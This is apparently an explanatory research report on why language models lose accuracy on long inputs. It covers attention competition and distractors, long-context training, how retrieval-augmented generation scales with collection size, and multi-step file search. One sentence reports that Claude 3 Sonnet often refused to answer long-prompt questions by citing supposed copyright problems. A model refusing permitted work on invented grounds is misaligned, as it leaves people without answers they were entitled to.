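With a lead of 10, the relevant token gets most of the attention in a text of 10,000 tokens and very little in one of 300,000. The lead has to grow with the logarithm of *N* to keep the token's weight constant. This increase is fairly small in absolute terms, since a text 30 times as long requires a lead of 13.4 instead of 10, although *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) calls the requirement steep.

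A single distractor token that also has a lead of 10 adds as much to the denominator as about 22,000 ordinary tokens, since *e*¹⁰ is about 22,000. At *N* = 10,000, this lowers the relevant token's weight from 0.69 to 0.41. Longer texts are also more likely to contain strong distractors by chance. If scores vary at random, the highest of 300,000 will usually exceed the highest of 10,000. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) bases its failure model on this effect.

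Measured scores fit this explanation. Gao and colleagues looked at the 1–2% of attention heads (the parallel attention operations in each layer) in Llama 3.1 8B that do most to locate relevant passages. In those heads, the right passage scored about 7 to 10 points above the repeated filler but only 2 to 3 points above the hard distractors. Hard distractors scored 5.83 points above repeated filler on average, so each of their tokens competed about 340 times as strongly. When hard distractors make up 10% of the filler, they account for about 97% of the competition. Replacing the first 10% of the repeated filler with hard distractors multiplies the total competition by about 35, and replacing the other 90% multiplies it by only about 10 more, which explains why the first few distractors reduce accuracy the most.

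Real models don't necessarily follow the formula, however, because it describes only one head. Different heads attend to different things, and once one head has copied the relevant information forward, later layers can use the copy. The irrelevant tokens also don't all score the same, because models learn to put spare attention on the first few tokens of the prompt, called attention sinks. Finally, the evidence is usually a whole sentence or passage, so the weights of many tokens add up.

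The lead is learned too, so training on longer texts can increase it. Designers can also build the increase into the model. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes one method, which multiplies all the scores by a factor proportional to log *N*. If the relevant token's lead is then *c* ln *N*, its weight is *N^c*/(*N^c* + *N*), which is at least one half when *c* is at least 1.

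Accuracy also does not fall in proportion to attention. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Yinuo Liu (2026) hid statements such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in longer texts and measured how much attention five small open models gave them. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, errors stayed rare until the statement's share of attention, in the heads that attended to it most, fell to about 0.35. The statement could lose about half of the attention it received in a short prompt before the model's answers got much worse. Gao and colleagues sharpened attention in Llama 3.1 8B by dividing every score by 0.9. The formula predicts an improvement, but accuracy fell at every share of distractors. The model had been trained without the change, and its other parts had adapted to the original attention weights.

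### Length when the model can find the evidence

The arithmetic concerns finding evidence. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether a longer prompt also makes a model worse at using evidence it can find. They took short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, split each into its evidence and its question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of essays between the two. To check that a model could find the evidence, they asked it in a separate run to copy out the problem exactly. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B copied 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems exactly, as often as with short prompts, but its accuracy in answering them dropped by 24.2%.

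Du and colleagues then tried to remove the distraction. Replacing the essays with blank space reduced the losses but didn't eliminate them. Next they masked the filler so the model couldn't attend to it, but kept the question in its original position, thousands of tokens after the evidence. At 30,000 masked tokens, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B still lost between 7.9 and 50 points on each task.

Larger commercial models lost much less accuracy. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on mathematics, about 3 on programming, 1 on general knowledge and none on simple sums. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on mathematics and lost less than 4 on the other tasks. The figures for Claude are hard to trust because two tasks have identical scores at every length, probably through a copying mistake.

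Yinuo Liu disputes the masking test because masking leaves an empty gap of thousands of positions between the evidence and the question, and such gaps never occur in training. Liu tested Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens, using random numbers, random words or a repeated sentence as filler. The model's accuracy at recalling the code was 96–99% when the filler was visible and 48–54% when it was masked. In this case, most of the loss came from the mask and almost none from the length.

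Blank space can also lower accuracy. On general-knowledge questions, the same model scored 59.1% with no filler. With 4,096 tokens of filler, it scored 57.5% with ordinary neutral text, 53.9% with masked text and 36.0% with blank space. Masked text and blank space, which Du and colleagues chose as the least distracting fillers, therefore reduce accuracy themselves, at least in a small model.

Another of their experiments used neither masks nor blank space. They had Mistral 7B copy out the evidence from the long prompt, then solve the problem in a short prompt containing only the copy. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the long prompt, this raised its accuracy on mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. The model could apparently find the evidence but solved the problem much better without the essays. Some of the harm may have come from the essays' content, though, since they are real text.

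Yinuo Liu's competing claim, that competition causes nearly all of the loss in accuracy, is also too strong. When Liu filled the prompt with statements in the same form as the evidence, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. But some of these statements gave the river a different code, and nothing showed which code was right, so no reader could have answered reliably. A prompt of 32,768 tokens contained about 50 such contradictions on average, so picking one of the codes at random would succeed about 2% of the time. When the added statements gave codes only for other things, accuracy was 97–100%, although Liu could measure this only up to 2,048 tokens. The experiment therefore shows the effect of contradictions more than the effect of ordinary distractors.

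Gao and colleagues tested the effects of length and content separately in longer prompts. They started with 131,000 tokens, 20% hard distractors and 80% random passages, and removed only random passages. In a second version, they reversed the proportions and removed only hard distractors. Accuracy rose by about the same amount in both versions until 47,000 tokens remained. The first version kept about 26,000 tokens of hard distractors, so the improvement came from removing passages unrelated to the question. Under the attention formula, removing those passages should bring almost no improvement if they compete as weakly as the repeated filler. Either random passages compete more strongly than that, or length matters in some other way. Below 47,000 tokens, removing hard distractors raised accuracy more, because almost none were left at the end. The comparison used two models of 7 and 8 billion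 parameters, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

Chroma tested stronger models on long and short versions of the same prompts, using 306 questions about chat histories that averaged 113,000 tokens. The short versions kept only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the models did considerably better on the short versions. Letting them reason before answering helped with both versions but did not close the gap. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't include the dates it needed, although they were there. This is the situation a Harrow employee would face. However, the long prompts contained distractors as well as unrelated text, so the result shows the combined effect of all the causes without separating them.

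### Training on long texts

Models learn mainly by predicting the next token, and nearby text is usually enough for that. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a longer context improves the prediction of only a few tokens. Early models were also trained on few long examples. MPT-30B, one of the models they tested, was trained on 1 trillion tokens in sequences of 2,048 and then on only 50 billion in sequences of 8,192. Training like this rarely requires a model to use a fact from thousands of tokens earlier.

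An older model, Flan-UL2, provides indirect evidence that training length matters. It was trained on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. Within that length, its accuracy differed by only 1.9 points between the best and worst positions for the passage containing the answer. On longer inputs, its accuracy dropped when that passage was in the middle. The longer inputs also contained more distractors, so the comparison doesn't prove that training length was the cause.

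Changing the training tests this explanation directly. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) trained Mistral 7B on invented questions about texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Each answer depended on one or more segments of about 128 tokens within the text. The resulting model lost much less information from the middle of its input. Its architecture had not changed, so at least part of the original weakness came from training.

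Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs*, tried something similar on harder questions. They divided long-context reasoning into five skills, including finding a fact, ignoring distractors, combining evidence from several places and calculating with values found along the way. They then generated about 4,000 examples by inserting small question-and-answer pairs into unrelated documents, and trained a 32-billion-parameter model on them by rewarding correct answers. Its average score on six long-context tests, including LongBench v2 and Loong, rose from 46.3% to 54.0%. The training inputs had at most 24,000 tokens and the test inputs up to 128,000, so the improvement carried over to longer texts.

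An improvement of 7.7 points from so few examples suggests that the original model lacked practice. But the average covers all lengths, so the model may have improved equally on short and long texts, and its accuracy may still fall just as fast with length. Gemini 3 Pro, the best commercial model in the comparison, averaged 72.3%, still far above the trained model.

*FocuSFT* (2026) links training and attention more directly. After standard fine-tuning, a model gave 13.5% of its attention to the content of a 4,096-token sample, and most of the rest went to tokens favored for their position. A training method designed to counter this raised the content's share to 41.4%. These results may not hold at 200,000 tokens, which is about 50 times the length of the sample.

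Training doesn't fix everything: the small attention-based models in the StateBench experiments never fully learned to follow swaps.

### Longer texts and harder questions

Questions usually get harder as real documents get longer, because longer documents contain more distractors, entries to count or changes to follow. Added length also lowers accuracy more on harder questions. Suppose a longer text lowers a model's chance of finding any one passage from 98% to 90%. The chance of finding what a one-passage question needs then falls by 8 points. The question about what the buyer of Harrow's subsidiary still owes needs three passages, and if the model finds each independently, its chance of finding all three falls by 21 points, from 94% to 73%.

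Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, found such a difference at very short lengths. They kept up to 256 tokens around each answer and added unrelated passages until the input reached 2,048 tokens. GPT-4.1 fell from 63.5% to 57.0% on questions that need one passage and from 57.5% to 30.5% on multi-hop questions. The multi-hop drop may be partly an artifact, because the 256 tokens can leave out the other fact that a multi-hop question needs. Without that fact, a model could still guess the only plausible name in a short passage, but each added passage would bring more names to choose from.

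Dhara and Sheth's simple attention model also predicts much larger losses than they found. It assumes that the evidence gets attention in proportion to its share of the tokens, so that attention would fall eightfold between 256 and 2,048 tokens. But GPT-4.1 lost only about a tenth of its accuracy on the single-passage questions.

StateBench separates difficulty from length more cleanly than Chroma's copying test does, because it keeps the layout of the updates the same in its easy and hard versions. In Chroma's test, models had to reproduce up to 10,000 repeated words with one odd word among them, and they did worse as the list grew. But a longer list also required a longer answer, which gave the models more chances to make a mistake.

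### Do current models show the same pattern?

Much of this evidence comes from short inputs, small models or models that companies have since replaced.

| Cause | Source | Longest input, in tokens | Strongest or newest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Liu and colleagues | About 15,000 | GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 1.3 |
| Mismatched wording | *NoLiMa*, as reported by Lee | 32,000 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Scout |
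| Wording, distractors and arrangement | Chroma | Each model's full context window | GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 |
| Share of hard distractors | Gao and colleagues | 131,000 | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-Next-80B |
| Length with evidence found | Du and colleagues | 30,000 | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 |
| Neutral against competing text | Yinuo Liu | 32,000 | Open models of up to 3 billion parameters |
| Lack of training | Xiao and colleagues | 128,000 | A 32-billion-parameter open model |

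Yen and colleagues found near-perfect recall in leading models at 512,000 tokens, which suggests that neither a fact's position nor the length of the input now does much harm to simple lookups. But their recall tasks name the item to find, so they don't test whether models can find evidence that is worded differently from the question.

At least one fairly large open model, gpt-oss-120b, still had trouble telling near-identical passages apart. The leading models' clearest failures come from what the question asks them to do. They do no better than guessing on StateBench's running totals and swaps, at input lengths where they easily find stated facts.

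Claude Mythos 5's decline on GraphWalks between 256,000 and 1 million tokens is harder to interpret. Chroma points out that a longer GraphWalks prompt contains a larger network, which makes the search harder. The decline could come from the extra length, the extra work or both.

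## What happens to retrieval-augmented generation as the collection grows?

With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the model reads the same amount of text however large the collection is, but a larger collection gives the search more chances to miss the right passage. On questions that need one or a few passages, RAG usually loses some accuracy as the collection grows, and the size of the loss depends heavily on how closely the other passages resemble the evidence. RAG does badly on counting questions even when the collection is only 200,000 tokens, because the model never receives most of the entries.

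### How a single search works

A basic RAG system prepares the collection once and then runs one search for each question. It starts by cutting the texts into chunks. *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions* (Koshorek, Granot and colleagues, 2025) built a typical system with non-overlapping chunks of 500 tokens, which would turn Harrow's three reports into about 400 chunks. Other systems let the chunks overlap, so that a passage cut off at the end of one appears whole in the next. *Long Context RAG Performance of Large Language Models* (Leng, Havens and colleagues, 2024), a study from the data company Databricks, started a new 512-token chunk every 256 tokens.

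The system then builds an index of the chunks. A keyword index records which words each chunk contains. BM25, the standard scoring rule for keyword indexes, gives a chunk points for each word it shares with the question. Rare words earn more points, and each repeat of a word adds less than the one before. An embedding index uses a second model to turn each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. A keyword search for "Leeds warehouse" would miss a passage that only mentions "the Holbeck depot", while an embedding search might find it.

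The system scores every chunk against the question and ranks the chunks. Some systems then rerank the best candidates with a slower model that reads the question and a chunk together. The language model then answers the question using the top *k* chunks. Koshorek and colleagues set *k* to 40.

Search time grows more slowly than the collection. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), increasing the collection from 5,000 to 50,000 documents raised the search time of the slowest 5% of queries by about 87% in the standard setup.

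### The same reading, a harder search

Suppose a system passes on 20 chunks of 400 tokens, or 8,000 tokens in all.

| Collection, in tokens | Number of chunks | Share the model reads | Chunks that outrank the evidence, at a 1% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 125 | 16% | About 1 |
| 300,000 | 750 | 2.7% | About 7 |
| 10 million | 25,000 | 0.08% | About 250 |

The last column assumes that each chunk without the evidence has a 1% chance of scoring higher than the chunk that has it. Under that assumption, retrieving the top 20 chunks is plenty for a collection of 300,000 tokens but far too few for 10 million. Real questions differ in how well they match their evidence, so the share of successful searches falls gradually as the collection grows.

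Accuracy depends on the search and on the reading:

$$A = R\,a_1 + (1-R)\,a_0$$

*R* is the chance that the top *k* chunks include all the evidence, and *a*₁ and *a*₀ are the chances of a right answer when they do and when they don't. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to fail: the search misses the passage, or the model misuses a passage it received. A growing collection lowers *R*. It may also lower *a*₁, because the other chunks in the top 20 are the closest matches from a larger pool, which makes them stronger distractors.

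Lucky guesses offset some of the loss. If a model answers 90% of four-option questions correctly when it has the evidence and guesses at random when it doesn't, accuracy falls only from 87% to 64% as *R* falls from 95% to 60%.

Correct answers from a model's memory can hide failed searches even more than lucky guesses can. Koshorek and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 questions about football World Cups without giving it any documents, and it got 71.2% right. Their RAG system, which had the Wikipedia pages and prompted o3 to ignore what it already knew, got 67.6%. On questions about invented hotels, o3 got 4.9% without documents.

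For a multi-hop question, *R* is the chance of finding every passage. If the search finds each of three passages 80% of the time, independently, *R* is 51%. It would be lower for the question about the debt of the subsidiary's buyer, because that question names neither company. A system that searches again after finding each passage can use the company names it finds.

### Measured losses in growing collections

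Several studies have kept the questions fixed and added other documents. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) measured the search alone on 143 multi-hop questions about Wikipedia, using a small embedding model. With 10 candidate chunks, the right one came first 69% of the time. With 2,489 it came first 27% of the time and reached the top ten 55% of the time. (The top ten always included it when there were only ten candidates.)

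*FormBench* (2026) went much further, using patents on formulations and adding between about 23,000 and 749,000 passages. It scored ten embedding models from 0 to 1 by how near the top of the first ten results they placed the right passages. All ten scored lower as the collection grew, with OpenAI's large embedding model falling from 0.497 to 0.235 and Voyage-3.5 from 0.341 to 0.063. Patents on similar mixtures are a hard case because recognizing the subject isn't enough to separate them.

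The effect on answers can be smaller. In *When to use Graphs in RAG*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared standard RAG with HippoRAG2 on old novels, first with one book and then with larger sets. HippoRAG2 extracts names and relations from the text, links them into a network and uses the network in its search. Their accuracy score is three quarters factual correctness and one quarter similarity in meaning to the reference answer.

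| Collection, in tokens | Standard RAG, facts | Standard RAG, complex reasoning | HippoRAG2, facts | HippoRAG2, complex reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56,000 | 64.7 | 58.6 | 60.1 | 53.4 |
| 603,000 | 58.4 | 41.3 | 60.0 | 56.7 |
| 1,132,000 | 58.0 | 43.2 | 59.2 | 54.3 |

When the collection grew from one book to 603,000 tokens, standard RAG's score fell about 6 points on factual questions and 17 on questions that require chaining several passages. Nearly doubling the collection again made no clear difference. HippoRAG2 started lower but its score stayed level, so at the largest size it led by 11 points on complex reasoning. Building its network for one 56,000-token book used about 330,000 tokens in model calls.

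*M-RAG* (2026) added documents to the collection while keeping the question, the answering model and the amount of retrieved text fixed. Its index, which searches short descriptions instead of full chunks, kept 88.8% of its single-document score on questions about stories, more than ordinary chunk search kept. That score was only 0.15 out of 1, though, so it had little room to fall.

Adding documents can also improve accuracy. Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Less LLM, More Documents*, enlarged the collections used to answer general-knowledge questions, and accuracy rose, in many cases by as much as it would have with a larger model. The added documents contained more passages that stated the answers. Harrow's 2025 report might help in the same way if it prints the 2024 rent beside the new one, but most of what it adds is other rents.

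### How many chunks to retrieve

Raising *k* makes the evidence more likely to be among the chunks, which increases *R*, but it also adds distractors, which may reduce *a*₁.

Leng and colleagues measured both effects in 2024, when context windows had just become long enough to hold hundreds of chunks. They gave 20 models prompts of 2,000 to 125,000 tokens, built from three collections: technical documentation, financial reports and Wikipedia pages. The recall column below is a simple average over the three collections.

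| Chunks | Prompt, in tokens | Evidence found (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Llama 3.1 405B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 49.6 | 46.7 | 44.5 | 36.8 |
| 5 | 4,000 | 71.2 | 67.1 | 59.1 | 54.7 |
| 13 | 8,000 | 80.0 | 72.1 | 61.5 | 53.6 |
| 29 | 16,000 | 85.3 | 75.2 | 62.3 | 52.3 |
| 61 | 32,000 | 91.4 | 75.9 | 59.4 | 48.5 |
| 125 | 64,000 | 94.7 | 76.9 | 58.7 | 38.3 |
| 189 | 96,000 | 97.0 | 76.9 | 51.6 | 29.6 |
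| 253 | About 125,000 | 97.0 | 76.7 | 42.6 | 15.0 |

GPT-4o improved until about 64,000 tokens and then stayed level. Llama 3.1 8B did best with five chunks. Assuming it answered correctly only when the search had found the evidence, it used that evidence about 77% of the time with five chunks and 15% with 253. The real rates are somewhat lower, because the prompts for two of the collections let models fall back on their own knowledge. That probably explains why o1-preview's accuracy with a single chunk, 58.2%, was higher than the share of evidence the search had found.

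Some of the decline had causes other than distraction. With longer prompts, Claude 3 Sonnet often refused to answer, citing supposed copyright problems, and DBRX, Databricks' own model, summarized the chunks instead of answering the question.

The three collections needed very different values of *k*. With five chunks, the search found 99.2% of the evidence in the Wikipedia pages but 28.7% in the financial reports, which needed 189 chunks to reach 91.6%. Size doesn't explain the gap, since the Wikipedia collection had about 84 million tokens and the financial one about 43 million, based on average document lengths. Financial reports repeat the same headings and phrases for every company and year, and Harrow's would too.

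Other studies from 2024 found that the best *k* depends on more than the model's size:

- In *In Defense of RAG in the Era of Long-Context Language Models* (2024), accuracy on questions about novels peaked at 16,000 retrieved tokens for Llama 3.1 8B and at 32,000 to 48,000 for the 70B version. Putting the chunks back in their original order helped when there were many of them. With 192 chunks, it raised multiple-choice accuracy from 81.2% to 88.7%.
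- In *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (2024), accuracy rose and then fell when a strong search supplied the passages. With BM25, a weaker search, it mostly kept rising or fell only slightly. One likely reason is that a weak search puts some of the evidence far down the list, so the later chunks are still worth having.
- *LongRAG* (2024) found 91% of the evidence with 200 short passages, but the answers got much worse because so many of the passages were near misses. With up to eight much longer units, accuracy rose or held steady.
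- In *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (2024), RAG scored 20.24% with one chunk and about the same as direct reading with more than 50.

*RAGGED* (2024) reports that retrieving too many passages can make a model score lower than it does with none. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) interprets the conflicting results as a sign that RAG is a temporary fix for models that struggle with long inputs. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues against retrieving the same number of passages (*k*) for every question, since questions need different amounts of text.

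These experiments used old models. Leading models now find stated facts in 500,000 tokens almost perfectly, so they can probably use far more chunks than GPT-4o could before accuracy drops. Small current models are still less accurate when a search chooses their text. Hamilton and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 mini and nano 162 questions about the manuals of three factory machines, all of which fit into one prompt. On average, the two models answered 73.1% of the questions correctly when they read the manuals directly and 65.4% when they used RAG with an embedding search, which had about one twenty-sixth of the token cost. Keyword search did worse than embedding search with both models.

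### Retrieval on LooGLE v2

Most questions in LooGLE v2 need evidence from many places, so they are a hard test for a single search. He et al. ran RAG on 645 of them with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4-9B. They cut each text into 512-token chunks and gave the models the 4 to 128 chunks most similar to the question.

| Average score (%) | 4 chunks | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | Full text |
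|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.3 | 16.1 | 16.6 | 19.8 | 24.5 | 24.7 | 26.3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 10.8 | 14.0 | 18.9 | 18.9 | 22.8 | 21.8 | 26.2 |

On average, RAG did worse than the full text at every *k*, and much worse with few chunks, but results differed widely between tasks. The next table compares 64 chunks (about 33,000 tokens) with the full text.

| Task | Llama, 64 chunks | Llama, full text | GLM, 64 chunks | GLM, full text |
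|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the cited statute | 9.7 | 25.8 | 6.5 | 27.4 |
| Choosing the cited precedent | 15.7 | 19.1 | 28.1 | 37.1 |
| Calculating a financial measure | 70.6 | 61.8 | 47.1 | 32.4 |
| Financial trends | 42.4 | 36.4 | 30.3 | 48.5 |
| Comparing companies | 25.4 | 17.9 | 25.4 | 17.9 |
| Game layout | 27.1 | 22.4 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| Players' habits | 30.9 | 25.5 | 27.3 | 16.4 |
| Game rules | 29.6 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 29.6 |
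| Tracing function calls | 20.8 | 30.4 | 25.6 | 27.2 |
| Finding changed files | 11.7 | 18.4 | 10.5 | 17.7 |

Both models did better with RAG when they had to calculate a financial measure, because the question names the company and the figures to look up. Both did worse with it on all the law and code tasks. The overall averages give more weight to tasks with more questions. If each task counted equally, Llama would score about the same with 64 chunks (28.4%) as with the full text (28.0%), while GLM would still be about 3 points worse with RAG. Most scores on the game questions are close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so they mean little.

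The law results probably reflect the search query more than retrieval itself. The question asks only which statute or case belongs in a numbered blank. It contains nothing about the dispute, so a search for similar chunks has almost nothing to match. He et al. also tried BM25 without a language model, using the text around the blank as the query and the top result as the answer. On the full set of law questions, this method chose the right precedent 46.8% of the time and the right statute 35.0% of the time, compared with 20.6% and 17.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and 81.7% and 69.4% for GPT-4.1, both reading the text directly.

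RAG with 64 or 128 chunks outperformed direct reading on inputs above 256,000 tokens. Both models have 128,000-token windows, and He and colleagues cut the middle out of longer inputs. On a 300,000-token text, direct reading therefore missed more than half of the input, while retrieval searched all of it. A model with a million-token window could read such a text whole, so the result only shows an advantage over truncated text. Letting the two models search repeatedly changed the averages by less than two points in either direction.

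### Why counting defeats a fixed number of chunks

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* that a count based on *k* chunks can't exceed the number of matching items in those chunks. If each chunk holds at most *m* items, the count is at most *k* × *m*, however many the collection contains.

Harrow's 600 shop entries take up roughly 325 tokens each, so twenty 400-token chunks hold about 25 entries. If management blames a new competitor in 120 entries, RAG can find at most about 25 of them, even with a perfect search. Covering all 600 would take about 500 chunks, or the whole 200,000 tokens, which amounts to reading the reports directly. A fourth report would increase the number of relevant entries, but 20 chunks would still hold only about 25.

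Koshorek and colleagues tested a collection of almost the same size, made up of 350 invented hotel pages with about 209,000 tokens. Their RAG system retrieved 40 chunks, which could cover at most 40 hotels, and answered 33.1% of the questions correctly. In another example, o3 had to find the average number of goals per World Cup. The search returned figures for only 13 of the 22 tournaments. o3 correctly averaged those 13 to get 133.8, but the right answer was 123.64.

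Raising *k*, the number of chunks retrieved, doesn't reliably make counts more accurate. Zhu and colleagues wrote questions such as how many papers in a collection apply to the legal domain. When they raised *k* from 5 to 20 for a basic RAG system using GPT-4o-mini, the share of relevant chunks it found rose from 4.2% to 9.3%, but the average error also rose, from 46% of the true count to 104%. At *k* = 50 it was 186%. The median error stayed between 43% and 50%, so a few large overcounts caused most of the rise. On a second set of questions, built from databases, the share of evidence found rose from 18.1% to 52.1% between *k* = 5 and *k* = 20, but the average error stayed at about 66%. These figures are noisy, because the share found fell at *k* = 50 on both sets, which should be impossible when the top 50 chunks include the top 20.

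When Zhu and colleagues added unrelated documents to their collection, expanding it from 4,755 to 16,294 chunks, the recall of basic RAG fell from 4.2% to 0.8%. They also dropped some questions at that point, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

One remedy is to do the reading in advance. Koshorek and colleagues had a model read every document once and fill in a row of a database table, with columns such as city and guest rating. A model then translated each question into a database query, and ordinary code did the counting. This answered 89.9% of the hotel questions with columns defined by hand, but 51.8% with columns chosen by a model. On financial reports, model-chosen columns gave only 23.4%, compared with 59.8% for ordinary RAG. The method also works only if the columns contain the information a question needs. A Harrow table with no column for the cause of falling sales couldn't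 be used to answer the question about competitors.

### How much a better search can recover

Training an embedding model on the right kind of text helps a great deal. Further training on the patents raised one model's score on the largest *FormBench* collection from 0.285 to 0.512, close to the 0.518 that the original version scored on the smallest. But the trained version still fell from 0.746 to 0.512 as the collection grew, losing the same 0.23 as the original. *FormBench* describes the trained model as degrading more slowly, which is true only if the loss is measured as a percentage of the starting score.

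In the Databricks financial reports, recall rose from 9.7% to 91.6% as *k* increased from 1 to 189 chunks. Reranking can move evidence up the list only if the initial search has already retrieved it, and it doesn't increase the number of chunks the model reads. Koshorek and colleagues tried reranking and adding BM25, and neither improved their results.

Embeddings also have a mathematical limit, which Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, worked out. Suppose every chunk and question is a vector of length one with *d* entries, and the search should be able to return any set of *k* chunks out of *n*, with each right chunk scoring at least 2γ above each wrong one. Two questions that call for different sets must then have vectors at least 2γ apart. Only so many vectors that far apart fit in *d* dimensions, which gives

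$$\binom{n}{k}\le\left(1+\frac1\gamma\right)^{d},\qquad d\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1+1/\gamma)}$$

With γ = 0.1, being able to return any set of ten chunks from a million takes at least 52 dimensions, and any set of 1,000 takes at least 3,296. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions, and most web-scale search uses fewer than 1,000. The real requirement is higher than these minimums. When Weller and colleagues adjusted vectors directly to return every possible pair from 100 documents, they needed more than 18 dimensions, while the formula gives 4. However, people ask for only a tiny fraction of the possible sets.

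Harrow is far from this limit. To be able to return every possible set of 120 of the 600 shop entries, embeddings would need at least 124 dimensions, and ordinary ones have several times that many. A standard system fails on that question long before reaching the limit, because it passes only 20 chunks to the model.

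## Does it help to let the model search and read in several steps?

Searching and reading in several steps has helped in most tests so far. A model that can search a text repeatedly and read short parts of it usually answers at least as accurately as the same model reading everything at once, and it does better on multi-hop questions than a model that searches only once. Reported gains over direct reading range from 0 to 40 percentage points, but the largest probably come from tests in which the model reading directly received only part of the text. Long searches also bring back the problem of long input, because the results of every step stay in the prompt.

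### Working through files

In iterative search, the model starts with only the question and the names and sizes of the files that hold the text. It replies with a command, the harness runs the command and adds the output to the conversation, and the model uses that output to choose its next command. The main commands that Belcak and colleagues supplied were grep, which lists every line that matches a pattern, and doc-read, which prints a passage of at most 8,000 characters. Grep scans the whole file, but only the matching lines enter the model's context.

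One of their recorded runs used four documents totaling about 404,000 characters, or roughly 100,000 tokens. The question asked for industries ranked by consumer-related infringements over three decades, excluding broadcasting. The model narrowed its search to one 657-line report and ran a single grep for several phrases, including "infringement notices" and "Broadcasting". One match, line 259, mentioned 12 notices and undertakings but broke off before naming the industry. Another, line 267, concerned a broadcasting firm. The model then opened lines 245 to 272, which contained the industries, the counts and the time span. They showed that the 12 belonged to airlines and that accommodation businesses had 4.

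The model would answer the question about the debt of the company that bought Harrow's subsidiary in much the same way, with each search using the name that the last one found. It can also reword a failed search and try again. If each search finds its passage 80% of the time and the model notices every failure, allowing one retry per search, with the same chance of success, raises the chance of finding all three passages from 51% to 88%.

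Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors*, recorded a longer chain of more than 15 operations on a collection of 100,000 web documents. From a few clues about a professional gamer, the model identified a game company, then one of its founders, the founder's spouse, her university and finally the player. Its second search already included the names of the company and its founders, which were not in the question, so the model must have supplied part of the chain from memory.

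### Seven tests at Nvidia

Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia compared this method with a baseline that was supposed to put the whole input in the prompt. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on seven long-input tests. The table gives scores in percent, with the searching model's context capped at 48,000 tokens on the needle test and 16,000 on the others.

| Test | Inputs | Opus 4.5, baseline | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.6 Sol, baseline | GPT-5.6 Sol, search |
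|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | 8,000 to 2 million words | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| Loong | Sets of reports, legal cases or papers | 70.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| AA-LCR | Document sets of about 100,000 tokens | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| Needle in a haystack | 16,000 to 500,000 tokens | 60.0 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 |
| RULER | 256,000 and 500,000 tokens | 62.5 | 95.7 | 65.5 | 96.4 |
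| Counting-Stars | 4,000 to 128,000 tokens | 98.5 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| BABILong | 64,000 to 1 million tokens | 67.1 | 92.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |

Search raised scores in thirteen of the fourteen comparisons and lowered them by 0.4 points in the other. The amount the model read grew much more slowly than the documents. On LongBench v2 and Loong, most conversations stayed within a similar range of lengths however long the documents were. But each score covers all the input lengths in a test, so the results don't show how accuracy changed with length.

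### What the direct readers received

Claude Opus 4.5 can take in at most 200,000 tokens. All the RULER inputs and many of the BABILong ones are longer, and Belcak and colleagues do not explain how the baseline handled them. BABILong has 550 questions at five lengths, so the full texts would average about 390,000 tokens if each length is double the previous one and has the same number of questions. The Opus 4.5 baseline used 131,000 tokens per question and the GPT-5.6 Sol baseline 126,000, about a third of the full-text average. On RULER, the two baselines used 175.5 million and 176.9 million tokens in total, although GPT-5.6 Sol's window is five times as large. Either both models received shortened texts, or the totals include text that Opus 4.5 never read.

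The scores also suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol was missing part of the text when it read directly. It found only 80% of the needles and 65.5% of the RULER answers, whereas Yen and colleagues found the same model close to perfect at 512,000 tokens on recall tasks taken mostly from RULER. The gains of 20 to 40 points on the needle test, RULER and BABILong are therefore good evidence that search works on texts too long for the context window, but poor evidence that it beats reading a text that fits.

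The Opus 4.5 baseline on LongBench v2 was probably a file-reading model without compaction, rather than a model given the whole text at once. The texts in that test average about 240,000 tokens, but the baseline took in only 35,000 new tokens per question and reused 524,000 from its cache, a pattern that arises when a model returns to the same conversation at each step. If the baseline did work this way, the drop from 68.0% to 67.6% (two questions out of 503) means that compaction barely reduced accuracy. It does not show that searching is as good as reading the whole text.

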